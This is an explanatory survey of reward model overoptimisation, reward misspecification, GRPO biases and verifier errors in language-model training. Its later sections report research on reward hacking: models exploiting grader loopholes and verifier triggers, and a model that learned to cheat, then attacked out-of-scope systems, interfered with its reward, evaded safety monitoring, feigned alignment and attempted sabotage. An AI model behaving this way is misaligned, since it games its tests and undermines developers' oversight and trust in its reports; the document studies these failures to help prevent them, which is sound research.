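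They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, and the other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence from the original policy of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

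$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors take over. Each method has its own values of both. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero:

$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\ \Rightarrow\ d^*_{\text{bon}}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*_{\text{bon}}=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

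$$\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d=0\ \Rightarrow\ d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*_{\text{RL}}=\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

For example, with made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 3.1, at a KL divergence of about 106, and falls back to zero at about 786. Reducing $\beta$ by 10%, to 0.27, moves the peak to a divergence of 223 and raises the gain there to 4.0, so a small improvement in the reward model can allow much more optimisation. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed under reinforcement learning.

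Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable for very small changes to the policy, because its slope is infinite at zero.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

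A KL penalty did not help either. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. This weakens the case for using the penalty to protect against a flawed reward model, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure of quality and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in quality.

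### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have $M$ comparisons and limit the policy's KL divergence from its starting point to a budget of $K$, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

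The theory gives every possible response an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of these responses suitable. This fraction is the overlap between prompts, and it determines how much comparisons collected for one prompt help with another. The average gain $\Delta$ can't exceed

$$\Delta\leq\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

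The proof has two limits, one from the KL budget and another from the data. The starting policy's choice of responses doesn't depend on their gold rewards, so its average gain is zero. By a standard inequality, a policy within the budget can then gain at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. Setting $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

$M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about any others. About $2pM$ of these responses suit a given prompt, so on average no policy can beat the best of that many random draws. The expected best of 100 normal draws is about $2.5\sigma$ above the mean, and for 1,000 draws it is only about $3.2\sigma$ above. The square root of the logarithm comes from this slow growth.

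Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses to produce a full ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of about $e^K$ suitable responses and picks the one ranked highest. For large datasets and budgets, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. If annotators sometimes choose the worse response, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same kind of growth.

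According to the theory, developers should set the KL budget near $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. When the budget isn't the limiting factor and $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 30{,}000}}-1\approx 11\%$$

The full expression, with $\log(1+2pM)$, gives 10%. If $p$ is only 0.001, it gives 25%, because the smaller dataset contains very few responses that suit any one prompt. Extra comparisons therefore help more when prompts have little in common, but the gain is still small for ten times as much annotation.

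### Testing the 2026 law

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and generated 300 pairs of responses to each. They trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and all 300,000 of these pairs. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach.

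For the smallest proxy with best-of-n sampling, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The results therefore support logarithmic growth much more clearly than they support taking the square root of the logarithm. With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$ for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. When the researchers made about a third of the labels differ from the gold ranking, the fits explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

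The experiment tests the shape of the growth but not the 11% figure, because each fitted curve has its own starting level and slope. It also provides little evidence about the KL budget. Best-of-8,192 sampling has a divergence of only about 8, so if $p$ were 1, the budget would become the tighter limit at about 1,500 comparisons. But the gain kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, which suggests that either the overlap between prompts was low or the proxies were well below the theoretical limit.

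The measured gains also depend on stopping at exactly the right point, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find each peak. Developers who can't measure the gold reward would probably stop too early or too late.

The biggest open question is whether the law holds for online training. Best-of-n only chooses among responses from the starting policy. The other method that Aouad and colleagues tested, *policy tilting*, gives each of those responses a weight proportional to $e^{\beta\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the response's proxy score and $\beta$ sets the strength of optimisation. In theory, this approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But online training changes the policy itself, which can learn to write text that would almost never appear among 8,192 samples from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human judgements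 to future work.

### Refitting on fresh rollouts

Since the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar responses, developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, refit the reward model and continue training. Repeating this process is called *iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The theory of Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover iterated RLHF, because they assume that the choice of response pairs is independent of the gold rewards. In iterated RLHF, that choice depends on a policy that earlier feedback has shaped.

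Gao and colleagues used their own law to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

The added gain is $\beta d\log k$. In the earlier example, splitting the distance to the peak into four rounds would raise the gain from 3.1 to 7.4. The benefit shrinks with each round, though. The second round adds $0.69\beta d$, the third $0.41\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\beta d$. Refitting also does not reduce the losses from random noise, which the $\alpha$ term captures.

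In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero after the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. Some overoptimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round, which fits the shrinking benefit in Gao and colleagues' formula.

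Refitting the reward model on all comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Because the set of comparisons keeps growing, each refit takes more compute than the last.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model every time was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy has learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its entropy had fallen, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights led to steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

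Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, did get good results by continuing from the current policy. They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. In place of a human expert, a stronger Claude model wrote detailed feedback and gave a score. A copy of the policy's own model served as the proxy, and the researchers refitted it every few hundred updates. The table shows how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores they recovered, and how many fewer expert samples they needed:

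| Proxy reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through written grading criteria | 35%, with about 50 times fewer | 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on less feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The written feedback was essential. When Ye and Benton trained the story proxy only to predict the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimised it within 200 updates of every refit, even though the proxy had as much data as in the largest fine-tuning run. Written assessments may teach the proxy why a response is good, whereas a proxy trained only on scores may rely on features such as length. The evidence is limited to two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

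Developers also need to know when to refit. If an update changes each response's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, the change in the average gold reward is approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{gold}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{gold}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update. Training should therefore help as long as the proxy's advantages correlate with the gold rewards. Ye and Benton found that this correlation fell during optimisation, fastest for the proxies that were easiest to exploit. But measuring it accurately took about 1,000 expert-scored samples, and in some later rounds the expert's score fell even while the correlation was positive.

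### Taking the most pessimistic score

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed. This relies on the models making different mistakes. Suppose three models give an ordinary good response scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and give a strange response 0.5, 1.1 and 5.0. The strange response has the higher average, 2.2 compared with 2.0, because one model mistakenly gave it 5.0. Using the lowest score instead favours the good response, with 1.9 compared with 0.5.

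Wolf and colleagues tried both approaches, using the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging and taking the lowest score both did much better, and by the fourth round they nearly matched refitting on all the comparisons. However, both approaches require running every reward model on every rollout. Pessimism also can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as a preference for length that comes from the annotators themselves.

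### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, keep the reward model unchanged and correct its score during the run. Their method, Dynalize, uses a large language model to look for suspicious patterns. Every five updates, this model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and sees which ones the optimiser is reinforcing. It can then add one penalty for a behaviour that the reward model seems to favour without good reason. A smaller model checks every new rollout against the list, and the reward becomes

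$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\times(\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

A response that scores 1.2 but triggers two penalties gets 0.2, less than a plainer response that scores 0.9 and triggers none. The software drops a penalty once none of the sampled rollouts trigger it.

The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. The story scores come from EQ-Bench Creative Writing:

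| | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Stories, peak | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training with Dynalize ended with lower reward-model scores but better benchmark results than training without it. Its final benchmark scores were higher than the peaks reached without it, so Dynalize did more than delay the decline. Those scores had still fallen a little from their peaks, so some overoptimisation probably remained.

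The counselling run produced 20 penalties, some for surface habits and others for the content of replies. Without Dynalize, over 90% of the final replies showed at least one of these behaviours, and the average was more than four per reply, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize. The patterns also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model does not score directly. In story writing without penalties, the share of reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

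The same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and graded the main counselling benchmark, so the results could partly reflect its biases. But Dynalize still scored higher when Kimi K3 graded the replies, with 4.06 against 3.54 for ordinary training. The method requires an extra check of every rollout, and it can only penalise a behaviour that has already appeared. The counselling data and reward model are private, so other researchers cannot fully repeat that experiment.

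### Restricting the direction of updates

Another approach leaves the reward alone and limits how the weights can change. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train the model briefly on clean examples. They break the resulting weight changes into separate directions, ordered by size, and keep the largest few. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient $G$ of each weight matrix with

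$$G'=U\Lambda U^\top G$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions they kept and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the larger ones. This removes the parts of an update that point in other directions.

Their preliminary study trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving them. It therefore tested a different flaw from the errors of a learned reward model. The table shows the share of the true reward that the model earned when the loophole was absent:

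| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Keeping fewer directions delays exploitation longer but gives the model less freedom to learn. With one direction, the model had not fully exploited the loophole after 400 updates, whereas under ordinary training it did so within about 50.

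Deng and colleagues argue that exploitation begins when training leaves the directions that improve real performance. In their runs, the main direction of change shifted more when the model exploited the loophole, but learning any new behaviour might cause such a shift. Restricting training to the chosen directions also removes much of each update, so part of the delay in exploitation could come from slower learning. Deng and colleagues did not compare the restriction with a lower learning rate. Developers also need clean examples to find suitable directions, and these may be hard to obtain for open-ended tasks.

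### Does refitting remove the problem or move it?

Baldo and colleagues used the behaviours that Dynalize had found to test whether a better reward model would be enough. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. They then trained a new policy on the refitted reward model alone. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, as before. When they ran Dynalize with the new reward model, most of the resulting penalties were for different behaviours.

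So this refit mostly replaced one problem with another. Accuracy on the original test set didn't reveal this, as it only went from 78.5% to 78.6%. However, the new comparisons targeted a fixed list of faults and did not include new judgements from psychologists. The preferred responses also had to score well under the old reward model, so the new one could have inherited mistakes that weren't on the list.

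In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the gold model scored fresh responses in every round, and overoptimisation shrank. Unlike human annotators, their gold model was consistent and cheap to query. Repeated refitting on fresh judgements can therefore reduce the problem, while patching known faults once is unlikely to. Even under these favourable conditions, four rounds did not eliminate overoptimisation, and a policy that had already overoptimised was hard to repair. Developers still need an independent measure of quality during each round, so they can stop before the damage carries over into the next.

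## How do mistakes in a reward's design change the model's behaviour?

Developers often write a reward themselves instead of learning one from comparisons. They may use a format rule, a verifier or a *rubric*, which is a checklist that a model judge applies. Many runs add several of these scores together. A mistake in such a reward affects training just as an error in a reward model does. For example, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for a playful style.

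### Omissions, scoring errors and misapplied rules

Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified if it ranks responses in a different order from the one its designers want. One cause is an omission. A mathematics verifier scores only the final answer, so it ignores most of what makes a reply good in conversation. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the effect by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts and varying both the prompts and the reward:

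| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training with the verifier produced about the same performance in mathematics and programming as training with the reward model, but far worse performance in conversation. More data of the same kind did not help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other developers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3% on conversation. The prompts also matter, because replies to a competition problem can differ little in conversational quality. Language models judged the conversation test and may share some of the reward model's preferences, but the gap remained on a second benchmark that corrects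 for length and formatting.

An omission from a reward does more harm when it concerns the point of the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a logic benchmark that instructs models to find a general rule but checks only whether the predicted labels are right. Trained models listed the labels case by case instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

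A reward can also misapply its own standard. If the known answer is 1/2, a checker that compares text will reject 0.5. Rejecting a correct response is a *false negative*, and accepting a wrong one is a *false positive*.

In other cases, a sensible rule also applies to responses it doesn't suit. For example, many runs penalise responses that hit the length limit, which discourages rambling but also punishes good reasoning that needed more space. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving cut-off responses out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

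A more accurate judge corrects scoring errors but not omissions from the rubric, so developers need to know which mistake they have made. In one medical experiment described in the survey, a strong judge's errors did not grow during training, yet judges comparing whole answers without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

### How several scores become one update

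When the reward $R$ is a weighted sum, GRPO's advantage for response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\mu_k)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the response's score on component $k$, $\mu_k$ is the group's average on that component, and $w_k$ is the weight. A component on which all the responses score the same contributes nothing, however large its weight. Otherwise, its influence depends on its weight times its spread within the group, so the component that varies most can dominate.

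Suppose correctness scores 0 or 1 and has a weight of 0.8, while style scores 0 to 10 and has a weight of 0.2:

| Response | Correct | Style | Weighted sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage if each component is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | −1 | +0.53 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | +1 | +0.71 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | +1 | −0.53 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 1.2 | −1 | −0.71 |

Correctness nominally has four times the weight of style, but the style scores cover a wider range. In this group, the optimiser reinforces one correct and one wrong response equally, so the update does not favour correctness. If the software normalises each component before applying the weights, the optimiser reinforces both correct responses and discourages both wrong ones.

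*GDPO* (2026) proposes this separate normalisation, followed by a second normalisation across the whole batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of components. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, uses the method because high-variance components could otherwise dominate.

Summing the rewards before normalising them also hides how much a response achieved. For example, if two goals are worth one point each and a prompt's two responses total 0 and 2, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. It gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 1, so a response that meets both goals gets no larger an advantage than one that meets a single goal. Normalising each reward separately gives −2 and +2 for the first pair and −1 and +1 for the second. In *GDPO*'s mathematics experiment, GRPO collapsed and the new method did not.

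Both methods divide by the spread, so they can magnify trivial differences. If all four responses in the table were correct, and two scored 5.00 for style and two 5.01, GRPO would still give advantages of −1 and +1. A slight, accidental preference in one component can therefore drive training once the policy consistently does well on the others.

Scale also matters when different prompts use different rewards. Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics prompts, which a verifier scored 0 or 1, and chat prompts, which a reward model scored. They divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's. The resulting model scored 81.0% on MATH500 and 46.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Using the reward model for both kinds of prompt gave 78.6% and 54.0%.

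### Length and difficulty biases in GRPO

Even a single, accurate reward can push the policy in unintended directions, because GRPO rescales it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that, clipping and the importance ratio aside, GRPO weights each token by

$$\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{|y_i|\;\text{std}(R)}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The policy gradient contains neither divisor. The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and each of them should get the full advantage.

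Dividing a response's advantage by its length causes a *length bias*. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the response is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. This weaker per-token penalty tends to make wrong responses longer. Among correct responses, shorter ones get more reinforcement per token.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards causes a *difficulty bias*, which gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Without the division, the average size of the advantages in a group of eight responses is 0.22 when one is correct and 0.50 when four are. With it, the averages are 0.66 and 1.00, so the prompt with one correct response gets 66% as much weight as the evenly split one, instead of 44%.

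Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops the standard deviation and replaces the response's length with a constant, such as the maximum length. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In both runs, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy. Part of the growth in response length in runs like R1-Zero's may therefore come from the formula rather than from better reasoning. The five open-source versions of PPO that Liu and colleagues checked also divided by length, although PPO's own formula doesn't.

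Later studies suggest that the size of the length bias depends on the run. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. It argues that the effect is larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that dividing by length made training unstable for a base model whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length, but not for a model that had already learned to write long solutions. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

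### How often do verifiers err?

Gupta and Joshi found that a verifier's typical error depends on what it checks and who built it. Rules that compare answers mostly reject too much, while language models that judge answers mostly accept too much, with exceptions:

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
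| Weak judge with medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Mathematics reward model, artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The settings of a rule checker can matter as much as its design. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests checkers by rewriting the known answer in a mathematically equivalent form, so any rejection is an error and no human needs to judge it. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites.

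Tests for programs often miss mistakes. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks, and its original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger test suite rejected, although only about half of those samples turned out to be wrong. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a deliberate search found an incorrect fix that passed the tests. When language models wrote replacement tests, 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution, so the repair replaced the error of accepting wrong programs with that of rejecting correct ones.

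### Do false positives do more harm than false negatives?

If errors are random, their effect depends mainly on one number. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. A correct response earns the reward with probability $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

For example, if a verifier has a 20% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate, $J$ is 0.5. The average advantage of a correct answer, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is then half what it would be with a perfect verifier.

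Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what follows for GRPO. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong response, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. When $J$ is positive, wrong responses die out and noise only changes how long that takes. When $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative, it learns to be wrong. Training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python confirmed the change of direction at zero. The model treats each prompt separately and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that a real run of fixed length will recover.

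The same formula shows when false positives slow learning more than false negatives do. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time and $J$ is 0.3. With 60% false positives and 10% false negatives, $J/\sigma$ is 0.62. With the two rates exchanged, it is 0.89, so learning is about 44% faster. Correct answers are rare in this example, so when false positives are common, they far outnumber the rewards for correct answers. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, false negatives slow learning more.

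In Rad and colleagues' coding runs with $J$ at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise. These success rates are low, so the order fits the formula. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found no consistent difference in coding runs with much higher success rates. The table shows the peak share of tests passed:

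| False-negative rate | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. According to the study, they should not be taken as evidence of a general preference.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, because the policy can learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added such errors to a perfect arithmetic verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, rewarding every response that contained a certain word reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a second trigger, accuracy stayed at 64.3%, and the policy did not exploit a trigger that was rewarded only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much reward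 it gained from it.

The starting value of $J$ is a poor predictor of this, just as test accuracy can hide a reward model's rare errors. If a trigger appears in 1% of wrong responses, $J$ starts at 0.99, but it falls to zero once every response contains the trigger. Real judges have the same weakness. With one yes-or-no judge, five of ten mathematics runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Systematic false negatives usually slow learning or limit how far it goes. Repairing a rule checker's false negatives raised one average score from 51.8% to 54.5%. Policies can also learn to avoid false negatives. When a checker rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese. Policies don't exploit every false positive. Weak MBPP tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged, and the false positives did not increase over 800 updates.

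Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use one. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model's earlier training data may have included the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A benchmark gain alone is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is good enough.

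### How a style reward spread goblins

OpenAI reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company noticed the change when users complained about an overfamiliar tone. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but users and staff saw a larger one after GPT-5.4.

The company then found that the words clustered in responses from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses therefore had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

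The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it scored the rollouts with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. That figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. No one had asked for creature words, but using them tended to earn a higher score for the Nerdy style.

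OpenAI applied this reward only to responses in the Nerdy setting, so it was not misapplied in the sense described earlier, but the habit still spread to other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so an update made for one setting can change the others.

The habit then spread to later models through reused outputs. Developers often train a model on good responses from earlier runs, and OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. Training on these examples made the words more likely in new rollouts, some of which could end up in the next dataset. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

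OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It used the words more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy setting, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex, its programming tool. This increase fits the explanation that reused data preserved the habit. That explanation is likely, but OpenAI reports no comparison run without the style reward, so it is unclear how much each step contributed.

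### What spreads when a model learns to cheat

A flawed reward can teach a model a harmless verbal habit, but it can also teach the model to cheat on its tasks. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how far learned cheating generalises. They trained a large model, the size of the company's Opus models, on 80 real training environments with known loopholes. They intended this as a plausible stand-in for a normal run without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

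The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit the environments. It then cheated in other graded tasks, some of them far more harmful. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it attacked systems outside the permitted scope to obtain the answers, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to interfere with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave dangerous weapons advice when that would satisfy a grader. In its written reasoning, it often expressed a strong wish for a high score.

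The model still appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving, so ordinary tests of behaviour would have missed most of the problem. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack, so the flawed environments are a plausible cause. However, comparing the two checkpoints alone can't separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of so much further training. The tests imitated real incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation. Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that cheating in training contributed to such incidents.

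An earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that misbehaviour spread more widely. According to its abstract, quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, they taught a pretrained model about possible exploits, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and attempted sabotage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

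The studies found that cheating can spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it, but their results differ on whether it affects behaviour when no reward is at stake. The model in the 2025 study received explicit information about exploits and started as a pretrained model, and either difference may have affected the result. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed up the 2025 study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effects outside Anthropic's environments.

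Teaching a model good principles beforehand may not stop it from learning to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained it on exploitable coding environments. This second stage raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38% on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat too. Rewarding them for following the constitution during this stage did not reduce their cheating. They cheated less than the original model on short text tasks unlike the training environments, but monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on code.

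### Repairing the reward and checking the results

Repairing a faulty test removes the incentive to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a project that sampled 16 programs per task to find weak tests. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives. In another project, stricter graders for tool-using agents reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. Developers have to repeat this work for each environment, though, and Rogero gives examples of agents that looked for a way around each new block.

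To catch false negatives, developers can have a small model recheck only the responses that a rule rejects. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. However, a verifier's greater accuracy on a fixed test may not improve training much. One verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

If the error rates are known, the software can correct the reward instead of the verifier. With $\tilde r$ as the observed reward, the corrected one is

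$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

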